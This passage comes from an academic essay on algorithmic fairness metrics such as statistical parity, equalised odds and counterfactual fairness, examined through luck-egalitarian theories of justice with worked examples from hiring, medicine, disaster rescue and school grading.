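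The objection that proofs hide moral choices is only partly fair to Heidari and colleagues. Their table makes the assumptions easier to see. It shows, for example, that anyone who justifies statistical parity on these grounds must assign every applicant the same effort-based utility. Heidari and colleagues also say that stakeholders and domain experts must decide what people are accountable for. But the objection does apply to the table's last column. A reader who takes "luck egalitarian" at face value could adopt predictive parity for the wrong reasons, and would have to work through the proof to see the mistake.

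### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari later developed a more general principle that does not depend on effort or on luck egalitarianism. It has three components. The justifier J is whatever makes unequal outcomes just, which could be need, responsibility or desert, depending on one's theory of justice. G is a person's socially salient group, in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, provided that membership does not itself justify inequality. U is the benefit or harm. Fair equality of chances holds if

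E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

for any two groups g and g′ and every value j, where E is the average. In words, people with equally strong claims should do equally well on average, whatever their group.

The principle is a test for imperfect procedures, which are meant to produce a just result but sometimes fail. The standard example is a trial. Convicting an innocent person is always an unjust result. If a court convicts 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men, Loi and colleagues say the procedure is also unfair. If it makes more mistakes about people born on odd dates than on even ones, those mistakes are still unjust, but the procedure can be fair, because birth dates do not define a salient group. A lottery can also be fair while producing many unjust results.

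The principle leads to different metrics depending on what J and U are.

| The benefit or harm (U) | What justifies inequality (J) | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The true outcome | Equalised odds |
| The true outcome | The decision | Predictive parity |

Loi and colleagues illustrate equalised odds with a city that gives cash to families to keep children in school. The cash is the benefit, and by assumption only children who would otherwise drop out have a claim to it. Suppose 40 of 100 Red children and 20 of 100 Blue children would drop out, and the city pays 80% of those children and 10% of the rest. It pays 38 Red children, of whom 32 (84%) would have dropped out, and 24 Blue children, of whom 16 (67%) would have. The Blue recipients therefore needed the money less on average. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that such a result is counterintuitive, but they accept it because it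 follows from giving equally needy children equal chances when base rates differ.

For predictive parity, Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and, after ten hours of practice, advises each client whether to race. They suppose that the only benefit is survival, and that clients who race against the advice have a weaker claim to survive than those who follow it. Fairness then requires that clients advised to race be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. They admit that they picked this view of justice to fit the metric. They expect cases that call for either metric to be very special, and do not consider this a defect in their principle.

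The same formula covers statistical parity, which they do not discuss in these examples. If the decision is the benefit and everyone has an equal claim to it, J is the same for everyone and the groups must receive it at equal rates. If J is a person's effort rank within their group, averaging over ranks again gives equal rates.

Unlike the luck principle, fair equality of chances gives a reason to compare colours rather than birth dates. Loi and colleagues assume that undeserved inequality between salient groups is unfair in its own right. They defend this assumption with intuitions about cases such as the innocent defendants, and say they do not aim to give a deeper argument. Anyone who uses their principle to support parity therefore relies on a premise about groups that luck egalitarianism does not supply.

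### Which metric matches lay judgments

These models leave the moral assumptions to society, which raises the question of which metric people find fair. To test this, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about predictions of future crime and another 100 about predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people of different races and genders, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they thought more discriminatory and explained why.

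Each participant answered at most 20 questions. A program chose each question based on earlier answers, to quickly find which of four metrics best matched the person's choices. It counted a metric as a match if that metric's estimated probability was above 80%.

| Metric that matched the participant's choices | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
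| Equal shares of wrong positive predictions | 2% | 0% |
| Equal shares of missed positive cases | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

Statistical parity was the clear favorite for both crime and cancer, although the researchers had predicted that people would care most about false positive and false negative rates for crime and about accuracy for cancer. The results for crime were similar for men and women, for people with and without degrees, and for liberals (80%) and conservatives (74%). This similarity matters because the sample was unrepresentative, with liberals making up 74% of participants compared with 33% of Americans.

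Equal rates may simply be easier to see than equal error rates. To check this, Srivastava and colleagues calculated all four measures for another 20 participants in each setting. Statistical parity matched 17 of the 20 for crime but only 9 of the 20 for cancer. They describe both results as a majority, but 9 of 20 is not a majority, so the finding for cancer is less secure. The written explanations also suggest that many people looked only at the predictions. A typical one, "It expected only black females to reoffend", does not mention who actually did. Another participant, who asked "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?", found the task harder than expected.

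The experiment gives little support to the argument from luck. Participants did not learn why outcomes differed between groups, so they could not tell whether a gap came from choice or circumstances. In the main test, they also could not choose between a more accurate algorithm and a more equal one. A separate survey offered that choice, with options ranging from 94% accuracy overall (89% for women and 99% for men) to 86% for both. People gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when mistakes could shorten lives or lead to jail time.

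A later study varied what people knew about the groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of whom had some knowledge of machine learning, about software that detects cancer in patients of two unnamed races. For each race, participants learned how much data there was and the accuracy of a model trained on that race alone. They then rated three versions of a joint system. For example, if the separate models were 88% and 78% accurate, the joint system might be 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other.

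Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they knew nothing about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. This is surprising, because the system with 88% accuracy for both races would have helped one race and harmed nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. The preference for keeping the gap was weaker when the race with the better results had more data, presumably because participants then suspected that the gap came from how researchers had collected the data.

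The study tested equal accuracy rather than equal rates of favourable decisions, so it does not directly contradict the earlier one. Its sample was also small and unusual, because the researchers kept only the 85 of 380 respondents who finished the survey and passed attention checks. Still, the study suggests that people's support for parity depends partly on what they think caused a gap. That is closer to luck egalitarianism than a fixed preference for equal numbers would be. However, a luck egalitarian would want to close the gap whichever explanation was right, because nobody in the study chose to be harder to diagnose.

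## When unequal starting conditions justify statistical parity

Ranking people's effort within their own group leads to equal hiring rates, but a luck egalitarian should accept that ranking only if unchosen circumstances caused the gap between the groups. An employer relying on the luck argument therefore has to know how the gap arose. Perhaps Reds grew up with fewer chances to learn the job, or perhaps they know it as well as Blues do and the employer's test underrates them. Each explanation could give a different reason for statistical parity.

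### What employers want to know and what they can observe

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) divides a decision into three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities on which the decision-maker would ideally base the decision, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. Nobody can observe these directly, so the observed space contains measurements that stand in for them, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the results. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies this division to bail. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime while free, but the records show only whether the police rearrested the defendant.

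Since the construct space is hidden, anyone who wants a fair decision has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that measurements preserve the real differences between people. If d_C(p, q) is how far apart two people really are in the qualities that matter, and d_O(p, q) is how far apart their measurements are, then for every pair

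|d_C(p, q) − d_O(p, q)| ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. The second assumption, "we're all equal", concerns groups. Individuals may differ as much as they like, but the distribution of true qualities is nearly the same in every group:

W(X_a, X_b) < ε

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount we would have to move people's scores to turn group a's distribution into group b's.

People usually make the second assumption when they suspect structural bias, which Friedler and colleagues define as measurements distorting the distances between groups more than the distances within them. A test that takes six points off every Red applicant is structurally biased, while one whose errors are random across all applicants is just inaccurate. As an example, they cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African American students, which casts doubt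 on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

The choice of assumption determines which kind of rule works. If the measurements are accurate, an employer who treats applicants with similar scores similarly also treats applicants with similar abilities similarly, and statistical parity would treat similar applicants differently. If the groups are equal in ability, equal hiring rates make their outcomes equal too, however much the test distorts their scores.

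If neither assumption holds, requiring parity can be discriminatory. Suppose 60 of 100 Blues and 40 of 100 Reds are qualified, and a faulty test passes all 60 qualified Blues but only 30 of the qualified Reds. With a better test, the employer would hire 60 Blues and 40 Reds. Hiring 50 from each group does more than correct the test's error, because it denies jobs to ten qualified Blues. Friedler and colleagues count this as discrimination against the group that does better on the qualities that matter.

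Friedler and colleagues also give a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ in ability but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They treat the two readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same, but for a luck egalitarian the readings are very different. Better tests of ability could refute the literal reading but not the second, which is a moral claim that already contains most of the luck argument.

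Friedler and colleagues link the choice to Roemer's question of when in a person's life society should stop equalising opportunities and start holding people responsible for their own efforts. A college that wants the highest achievers at eighteen may take grades at face value, while one that sees admission as a way to reduce class differences will treat applicants as if their backgrounds had been equal.

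### One applicant at four stages

Hertweck and colleagues separate the two readings by adding an earlier stage, innate potential. They borrow it from Rawls, who distinguished people's native endowments from the abilities they develop. They use the example of hiring for a sales job. Suppose Rosa, who is Red, and Bruno, who is Blue, both apply and we can score them at every stage.

| Stage | What it contains | Rosa | Bruno |
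|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | How good each could have become, fixed at conception | 80 | 80 |
| Abilities | How well each can sell now | 70 | 80 |
| Measurements | What the CV, interview and test show | 64 | 80 |
| Decision | The company hires anyone with 75 or more | Rejected | Hired |

Rosa's parents had little money, so she took odd jobs while Bruno did an unpaid internship. As a result, her real ability was ten points lower than it would have been. Hertweck and colleagues call this life's bias, their term for anything that gives people with equal potential unequal abilities. Measurement bias then lowered her score by six more points, because the test uses vocabulary that few Reds know and the job does not require. If a manager had also marked her down for being Red, that would have been direct discrimination, which occurs between the measurements and the decision.

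Rosa scored 64 points, but a perfect test would give her 70. If the company hired everyone above 68, correcting the test would get her the job. With a threshold of 75, she would also need either better training or an allowance for the internship she missed. The company cannot tell from her score how much of the shortfall comes from each bias.

"Life's bias" is meant to be a neutral term, so some of it may be just. Luck egalitarians and followers of Rawls disagree about which parts are just. But Hertweck and colleagues think American society is very unjust under both theories, so in practice followers of either would often object to the same gaps.

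### The candidate rule and the argument from responsibility

Taken literally, the framework of Friedler and colleagues implies that an employer should use statistical parity only when the test is biased and the groups have equal abilities. Rosa's missing internship would then be irrelevant. Hertweck and colleagues think this unsatisfying as a moral view, because people's abilities may themselves be the product of injustice. They propose what they consider the most natural extension:

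Use statistical parity if and only if

1. the groups have equal innate potential, and
2. there is measurement bias or unjust life's bias, or both.

The argument for treating the two biases alike is that it is unfair for people to be disadvantaged by factors they are not responsible for. Rosa did not write the test, so she is not responsible for the six points. She did not choose her parents' income either, so she is not responsible for the ten. If the company ought to correct for the six points, it ought to correct for the ten for the same reason. A luck egalitarian will find this argument hard to reject, because it applies the luck principle at two points in a person's life.

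The difference between the two biases still matters to people who aren't luck egalitarians. Hertweck and colleagues note that a second argument, from merit, applies only to measurement bias. If two people contribute equally and a biased measure makes one of them look better, the other loses something they had earned. A person who believes in rewarding merit can therefore object to a biased test, but may see no reason to offset Rosa's ten points, because they are a real difference in how much she can sell.

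The downside of correction also differs. In the table below, 100 Blues and 100 Reds apply, and 60 of the Blues have the potential to qualify, do qualify and pass the test. Each row gives a different history for the Reds.

| What happened to 20 Reds | Had the potential to qualify | Qualified | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test failed them although they were qualified | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Bad schools kept them from qualifying | 60 | 40 | 40 |
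| They freely chose to train for something else | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The employer sees only the last column, which is the same in all three histories. If the test is at fault, a better test will find 20 good workers, and both colours will reach a rate of 60% without a parity rule. If the schools are at fault, hiring 20 more Reds means hiring people who cannot yet do the job, and somebody has to pay to train them or accept worse work. If the Reds chose freely, a luck egalitarian has no complaint. (Whether so many more Reds than Blues would choose this way without some unchosen cause is a separate dispute.) Even an employer who could measure qualifications perfectly could not tell the second history from the third, because the difference lies in the applicants' past.

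The rule also requires closing the whole gap between groups if there is any unjust bias. Suppose the groups have equal potential, 60 Blues and 40 Reds are qualified because of their free choices, and a faulty test passes only 30 of those Reds. Because the test introduces measurement bias, the rule requires parity. But the only injustice is to the ten qualified Reds who failed, and fixing the test would remove it while leaving a gap of 60 to 40.

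### A therapy that helps only the sick

Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule themselves, on the basis of two counterexamples. In the first, both conditions hold but parity seems wrong.

A severe congenital disorder causes great pain and an early death. Everyone has the same natural risk of it, so the groups have equal potential. But breathing in certain pollutants during pregnancy raises the risk, and green mothers are more likely to live beside the factories that emit them. They live there because employers discriminate against them and they cannot afford to move. The higher rate of illness among green children is therefore a clear case of unjust life's bias.

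Doctors develop a therapy that cures the disorder but works only before birth. It leaves the patient with a migraine about once a month, so it is well worth having for someone who would otherwise be ill but only harms anyone else. A computer program predicts with perfect accuracy which children will have the disorder.

Suppose each group has 1,000 pregnancies, and 30 green and 10 orange children would be ill. Even if the doctors choose as well as they can, treating equal numbers in each group harms at least 20 children.

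| Children treated | Ill children left untreated | Healthy children given migraines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 green, 10 orange (perfect predictor) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 of each | 20 green | 0 |
| 20 of each | 10 green | 10 orange |
| 30 of each | 0 | 20 orange |

Hertweck and colleagues argue that nobody has any complaint against the perfect predictor, even one that other considerations outweigh. Every child who would have been ill gets the cure, every other child avoids the migraines, and no other policy would suit any of them better. Parity, by contrast, harms some children and helps none. This differs from the usual utilitarian objection that parity lowers total welfare, because utilitarians will sacrifice some people if others gain more, whereas here nobody is sacrificed.

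The case shows that equal potential and unjust life's bias are not enough to make parity right. Parity could still be right in hiring. Hiring 50 Blues and 50 Reds also produces 20 mistakes, but the ten unqualified Reds who get jobs gain something they wanted. A defender could therefore restrict the rule to goods that everyone is better off having. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate this answer and reply that many familiar decisions do not involve such goods. A student may be harmed by admission to a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole returns to prison with a worse record. The restricted rule would therefore cover fewer cases than one might expect, but it would still cover many jobs.

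A luck egalitarian can also give up the rule of equal treatment rates without giving up luck egalitarianism. Treating more green children makes people's lives more equal because it removes most of a disadvantage that nobody chose. Some of the disadvantage remains, since 30 green children and only 10 orange ones will grow up with migraines. The luck egalitarian can ask for compensation for these children and for cleaner air, neither of which requires equal treatment rates.

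Statistical parity could leave both groups worse off even when doctors cannot predict outcomes perfectly. In a medical example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an untreated patient has an expected utility of −0.4. Treatment raises this to 0 if there are no side effects and lowers it to −0.8 if there are, so a patient should accept treatment only if the probability of side effects is below 50%. If a smaller share of minority patients falls below that threshold, equal treatment rates require doctors to treat some minority patients who would do better untreated and to turn away some majority patients who would benefit.

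### Rescue drones after a flood

In the second counterexample, parity seems right although the rule does not call for it. After a flood, a program decides where to send rescue drones. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the thinly populated suburbs. A flight to the city is more likely to save someone, so a program that maximises the number of survivors will send nearly all the drones there. Hertweck and colleagues suppose that an orange person's chance of rescue is then ten times that of a green person.

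Hertweck and colleagues describe a rescue case that meets none of the rule's conditions. People may be born with a disposition to live in one place or another, so the groups need not have equal potential. Nobody pressures anyone to live anywhere, and there is no prior injustice or faulty measurement. The groups live apart only because each mildly prefers neighbours of its own colour, which the economist Thomas Schelling showed can be enough to produce segregation over time. Hertweck and colleagues still conclude that both groups should have the same prospects, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody should lose their life for living in a suburb.

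They admit that this example is less secure than the first, because sending drones to the suburbs means saving fewer people overall. They would accept a compromise between saving the most people and equalising the chances. An invented example shows how many lives could be lost by equalising the chances. Suppose there are 1,000 Oranges and 1,000 Greens, with 900 Oranges and 100 Greens in the city and the rest in the suburbs. The rescuers have 150 flights, each of which saves four people if sent to the city or one if sent to the suburbs.

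| Policy | Oranges saved | Greens saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every flight to the city | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Give everyone the same chance, wherever they live | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Save as many as possible while saving equal numbers of each colour | 180 | 180 | 360 |

Under the last policy, 70 flights go to the city and pick up all 100 Greens there before taking 180 Oranges. The other 80 go to the suburbs and pick up only Greens. The policy satisfies statistical parity, but the flights pass over drowning Oranges to reach their Green neighbours, and an Orange in the suburbs has no chance of being rescued.

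The intuition behind the example must therefore be about individuals. The philosopher John Broome, whose view *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses, holds that when people have equal claims to an indivisible good, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. This explains why the suburbs should get some of the flights. On this view, the first and last policies are both unfair, and equal rates for the two colours are justified only because they follow from equal chances for everyone.

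If we accept the intuition about the drones, parity can be right without any earlier injustice. A defender of Hertweck and colleagues' rule could reject the intuition because 360 extra deaths are too many, or could limit the rule to decisions that select people by ability, such as hiring and admissions, since the drones do not reward ability. The example is easier for luck egalitarians to accept. It counts against Hertweck and colleagues' rule, and they themselves appeal to something close to the luck principle in discussing it, namely that people are not responsible for failing to live in a crowded place.

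Both counterexamples depend on how the decision affects the people concerned, which the rule leaves out. Hertweck and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest judging a metric both by what caused the differences between groups and by how the predictions distribute benefits and harms.

### Adjusting scores instead of rates

Even where the luck argument calls for a correction, statistical parity is only one way to make it. Binns matches each belief about the cause of a gap with both an individual measure and a group measure.

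| Belief about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Compare raw scores | Equal calibration (a given score means the same chance of success in every group) |
| It comes from unjust structures | Adjust scores for group disadvantage, then compare | Statistical parity |

The college that counts a disadvantaged applicant's 1,500 points as 1,600 uses the individual measure in the second row. To see how this measure relates to parity, suppose Blue applicants average 1,100 and Red applicants average 1,000, both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, and the college admits everyone above 1,200.

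| Points added to each Red score | Blues admitted | Reds admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 16% |
| 50 | 31% | 23% |
| 100 | 31% | 31% |

If adversity explains the whole 100-point difference, the adjustment leads to the same admission rates as statistical parity. If adversity explains only half, the college can add 50 points and leave the rest of the gap. The candidate rule doesn't allow this partial adjustment. Binns therefore presents parity as suitable when the simplest workable assumption is that disadvantage accounts for the entire gap. He also mentions that a group with low scores might be better qualified than average if all the bias were removed, in which case parity would correct too little.

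Adjustments can also be based on each applicant's own history. Rosa would get six points for the biased test and ten for missing the internship. A Red applicant whose parents paid for an internship would get only the six, and a Blue applicant who couldn't afford one would get the ten. A luck egalitarian should prefer this to parity or a flat bonus for every Red, because it gives the help to the people who had the bad luck.

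It is hard to know how much to add to an applicant's score. Binns acknowledges that decision-makers will struggle to establish which differences come from choice and how much of a gap they explain. He adds that it is even more contentious to decide how far a particular college or bank should be responsible for correcting inequalities in society. A college that uses parity only has to count the applicants it admits from each group, but it still assumes that disadvantage explains the whole gap. Under either method, an applicant who loses a place despite a higher raw score will object, and the college will have to reply that the raw scores were misleading or unjust.

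### Metrics that preserve existing gaps

In 2020 England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to predict the grades. It matched each school's results to its past performance, so an outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record got a lower grade than she deserved. After a public outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, point out that this fixed the algorithm's error but not the unequal education that had produced the weak records. In the terms of Hertweck and colleagues, the algorithm's error was a measurement bias and the unequal education was life's bias.

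Wachter and colleagues sort fairness metrics by whether satisfying them could ever require more than the first kind of correction. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a perfect classifier, which reproduces the outcomes in its data without error, always satisfies it, whatever gaps the data contain. All other metrics are "bias transforming". The employer with the perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity while hiring 60 Blues and 40 Reds, so both metrics are bias preserving. Statistical parity is bias transforming. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, they class eleven as bias preserving outright and two more as bias preserving if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute.

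The inequalities a metric preserves depend on which outcome the data record. If "qualified" means that a past manager chose to hire the person, equalised odds will preserve the manager's prejudices. If it means that the person passed probation, equalised odds may preserve the effects of a hostile workplace. If it records true ability, equalised odds rules out a test that rejects qualified Reds more often than qualified Blues, but it preserves the effects of unequal schools.

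Mainly for legal reasons, Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for important decisions about people where there is a known history of inequality. They read European Union anti-discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality, which requires institutions to reduce historical disadvantage as well as to treat like cases alike. They do not think bias-preserving metrics are illegal, but they advise organisations that use them to be ready to justify any remaining gap in outcomes between groups. Their preferred metric is a conditional form of statistical parity. For example, a bank might approve equal shares of black and white applicants within each salary band, but it would have to defend conditioning on salary.

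Luck egalitarians would focus on the choice of which characteristics to hold fixed when comparing groups. If black applicants earn less because of bad schools, comparing people within salary bands treats the difference in salary as acceptable. Readers may also misunderstand the word "bias", which Wachter and colleagues use for any systematic tendency to favour one group, whether or not it is unjust. A metric that transforms such a bias will close a gap whether it came from free choices or from poverty.

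They also warn against applying statistical parity blindly. If a bank lends to people who cannot repay because their salaries are low, some of them will go bankrupt and the inequality will grow. Binns's lending example shows when this is likely. He imagines that women have worse repayment records than men, partly because clerks gave men more time to pay and partly because more women are single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the gap comes from the clerks' leniency, women are as able to repay as men, and lending to both at the same rate does no harm. If it comes from single parenthood, equal lending will burden some women with debts they cannot manage. In that case, a luck egalitarian might prefer cheaper childcare or a more flexible repayment schedule.

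According to Wachter and colleagues, bias-preserving metrics are good enough where the true outcomes are known exactly (as with a biopsy result), where those outcomes are unbiased, or where the disparity has already been justified in law. The exception for known outcomes agrees with the conclusion about the prenatal therapy, that the doctors should follow the perfect predictor however unjust the cause of the illness. Researchers may also have reasons to preserve a gap when they are only trying to describe the world. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of search engines, takes a bias-preserving approach to check whether the engines add to existing gender bias.

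### Equal outcomes through unequal decisions

Recent technical work mostly treats unequal acceptance rates as a reason to look further. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) says statistical parity is popular in legal and professional standards because it can be measured without knowing the true outcomes. The paper recommends checking whether base rates differ before relying on the metric. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that statistical parity neither proves nor rules out discrimination.

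Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives examples of both failures. A model may select fewer women only because fewer women in the data have a relevant qualification, in which case enforcing parity could make the model less useful. Another model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on a second, so that the effects cancel out and the rates look equal. For the first problem, Ferrara proposes testing whether a gap remains among people with the same relevant features. This test would expose a biased decision, but it takes the qualifications as given, so it cannot show whether the women had a fair chance to obtain them.

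A more direct case for equal outcomes comes from research on sharing limited help. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) describes ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs health programmes by mobile phone for millions of new mothers. Some mothers, often from marginalised communities, engage less than others. ARMMAN tries to give these mothers priority for extra calls, so that engagement afterwards is equal across demographic groups.

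Equal outcomes of this kind are usually incompatible with equal decision rates. Let s_a be the average starting position of group a, r_a the share of the group that gets help, and b the benefit of the help, which we can assume is the same for everyone. The group's average afterwards is s_a + b × r_a. For groups a and b′ to end up equal, we need

r_b′ − r_a = (s_a − s_b′) / b

The charity should call the same share of each group only if the groups started in the same position. Suppose mothers in one group listen to an average of 60% of the messages and mothers in another to 40%, and an extra call raises the share a mother listens to by 40 percentage points. If the charity calls half of each group, the averages rise to 80% and 60%, and the gap stays at 20 points. If it calls a quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second, both averages reach 70%.

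The same reasoning applies to jobs if what matters is how well off people are overall. Suppose Reds have smaller savings and worse housing than Blues through no choice of their own. Hiring both groups at the same rate would then leave Reds worse off on average, so a luck egalitarian who wanted hiring to remove the whole disadvantage would have to hire Reds at a higher rate.

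## What fairness metrics leave out of an egalitarian principle

If equal hiring rates can leave Reds worse off than Blues, a luck egalitarian must ultimately want to equalise something else. Cohen wanted equal access to advantage, Arneson equal opportunity for welfare, and Dworkin equal resources. The economist Amartya Sen proposed capabilities, meaning the things a person is actually able to do and be. A job contributes to all of these, but the same job can contribute much more to one person's life than to another's.

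### What a favourable decision is worth

Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 Blue applicants and 50 of 100 Red applicants at $40,000 a year. The Reds live further away, so commuting costs each of them $6,000 a year, compared with $1,000 for each Blue. A job is worth $39,000 to a Blue and $34,000 to a Red. The average gain per applicant is $19,500 for Blues and $17,000 for Reds. Statistical parity holds, but the groups have not gained equally. To equalise the average gains with 100 jobs, the employer would have to hire about 47 Blues and 53 Reds. It could also run a bus, which would help the Reds without taking a job from any Blue.

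A defender of group metrics can reply that we should compare what decisions are worth instead of counting them. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What’s Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, do this by letting U stand for the utility a person gets from a decision and comparing its average across groups:

E(U | A = a) = E(U | A = b)

This answers the objection to the usual formulas, but it requires measuring U. An auditor can use an employer's records to count the people it hired. The auditor would also need to know about each person's travel costs, savings and other job options to estimate what the job was worth to them.

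Egalitarians also disagree about what U should be. Suppose it means satisfaction, and Reds expect so little that they are delighted with any job. Each job then satisfies a Red more than it would a Blue, so the employer could equalise average satisfaction by hiring fewer Reds. Someone who cares about resources or capabilities would find this perverse, because the low expectations probably result from the Reds' disadvantage. Defining U therefore means taking a side in the dispute about what people should have equally.

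### One decision and a whole life

Luck egalitarians usually compare how people's lives go as a whole, whereas a metric covers one kind of decision by one organisation. A gap in a single decision can disappear over a lifetime. Car insurers charge young drivers more, so a comparison by age shows a gap at any given time. But if the practice lasts, everyone who reaches middle age will have paid the higher price when young and the lower one later. This defence does not apply to a gap between Blues and Reds, because people do not move between those groups as they age.

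Small gaps can also compound. Suppose a college, a firm that offers internships and an employer each select 50% of the Blues who reach them and 42.5% of the Reds. Each organisation passes the four-fifths rule, because 42.5% divided by 50% is 0.85. But 12.5% of Blues (0.5³) get through all three stages, compared with 7.7% of Reds (0.425³). The overall ratio is 0.61, well below the 0.8 threshold, but an auditor who checked each organisation separately would miss this.

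The best reply is that no employer can make people's lives equal, so each organisation should do its own part and leave the rest to schools and taxes. This is reasonable, and Dworkin's scheme for taxing talent assumes a similar division of labour. But luck egalitarianism is only a principle about which inequalities are unjust, not about which organisation should correct which part of them. An employer who accepts it therefore needs a further argument that its own part is to equalise hiring rates.

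### Allocation that counts what people already have

Some computer scientists have tried to include people's starting positions in the rules for a single allocation. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, the 2026 paper that describes ARMMAN's calls to new mothers, does this for goods that cannot be divided. It starts from envy-freeness, which holds when nobody would prefer another person's share. This is often impossible with indivisible goods, so researchers usually accept a weaker condition, that any envy must disappear once we remove one item from the other person's share. If we ignore starting positions, some allocation of all the items always meets this weaker condition.

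The paper adds a number b for what each person already has. If X_i is person i's share and u_i is how much i values a set of items, then i does not envy j if

b_i + u_i(X_i) ≥ b_j + u_i(X_j without one item)

or if j receives nothing. One of the paper's examples has four identical items and two people, whom we can call Jo and Ira. Jo starts with 1 and gains 3 from each item, while Ira starts with 10 and gains 10 from each.

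| Jo's items | Ira's items | Jo's comparison | Ira's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No envy | 10 against 31: envy |
| 3 | 1 | 10 against 10: no envy | 20 against 21: envy |
| 2 | 2 | 7 against 13: envy | 30 against 11: no envy |
| 1 | 3 | 4 against 16: envy | 40 against 1: no envy |
| 0 | 4 | 1 against 19: envy | No envy |

Every way of sharing all four items leaves somebody envious because Jo and Ira value the items so differently. The paper therefore proposes a weaker standard that people can always meet, and a simple procedure for meeting it. Those who start with the least take turns choosing items, and others join once everyone already choosing has caught up with them. Jo would take three items and reach 10, and Ira would then join with one item left.

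This approach is closer to luck egalitarianism than statistical parity is, because it compares individuals and considers what they end up with. But it doesn't account for how people came to be in their starting positions. Someone who gambled away their savings gets to choose as early as someone who was born poor, although a luck egalitarian would give priority only to the second. The model also assumes that we know everyone's starting position and can compare these positions on one scale.

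### Metrics as tests of approximate justice

Hertweck and colleagues relate metrics to egalitarian principles differently. Most theories of distributive justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals. For egalitarianism, the ideal is that equally deserving people have equal utility. Since no real system achieves this, they propose two tests. The first measures how far individuals are from the ideal, for example by the variance of their utilities. The second checks for what they call structural injustice, where departures from the ideal fall more heavily on some groups than on others. They place group metrics in the second test.

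They illustrate the difference with an exam. Suppose 100 students all deserve a B, and a biased teacher gives a B to the 95 in one group and a C to the five in the other. If a B counts as 3 and a C as 2, the variance is only about 0.05, so the grades are nearly equal among individuals, but the teacher has marked down every member of the smaller group. A bank clerk who decides each loan by tossing a coin treats equally deserving applicants very unequally, with a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no decision, but neither group is more likely to be refused.

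This account makes it easier to see why nobody has managed to derive a group metric from a principle about individuals: the two answer different questions. But we cannot measure departures from an ideal without knowing what the ideal is. If U* is the utility a person ought to have, equal average departures require

E(U − U* | A = a) = E(U − U* | A = b)

This amounts to equal average utility only if U* has the same average in both groups. For a luck egalitarian, U* depends on people's choices. When 60 Blues and 40 Reds freely take the training course, hiring those 100 people matches the ideal, while hiring 50 from each group gives Blues ten jobs too few and Reds ten too many.

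The ideal also affects what we should compare. Suppose the aim is for everyone to have enough food, and a person needs 100 units to survive. In one group, 95 people have 101 units and five have 20, so the average is about 97. In another, 95 people have 99 units and five have 200, so the average is about 104. The second group has the higher average even though 95 of its members will starve. For such aims, Hertweck and colleagues compare the share of each group that has enough. Luck egalitarians who guarantee everyone a decent minimum, as some do in reply to Anderson, would need a similar test.

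It is less clear why the distribution of departures across groups matters. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six equally talented and motivated people. Those whose names begin with B belong to a marginalised group.

| Hourly wage | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | Anna | Berta | Anton | Basti | Adriana | Barbara |
| Second distribution | Berta | Basti | Barbara | Anna | Anton | Adriana |

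They argue that anyone who cares about structural injustice should prefer the first distribution. Most people would probably agree. But the six wages are the same in both distributions, so a luck egalitarian who compares individuals finds both equally unjust. The preference for the first must come from another concern, perhaps about what the second reveals about how employers treat the marginalised group.

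### The same person in another group

Another kind of metric compares a person with how the same person would have fared in a different group. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan (2023), in *Egalitarian Machine Learning*, pay particular attention to this idea, called counterfactual fairness. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group. If D(a) is the decision someone would get as a member of group a, the condition is

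D(a) = D(b)

for any two groups a and b.

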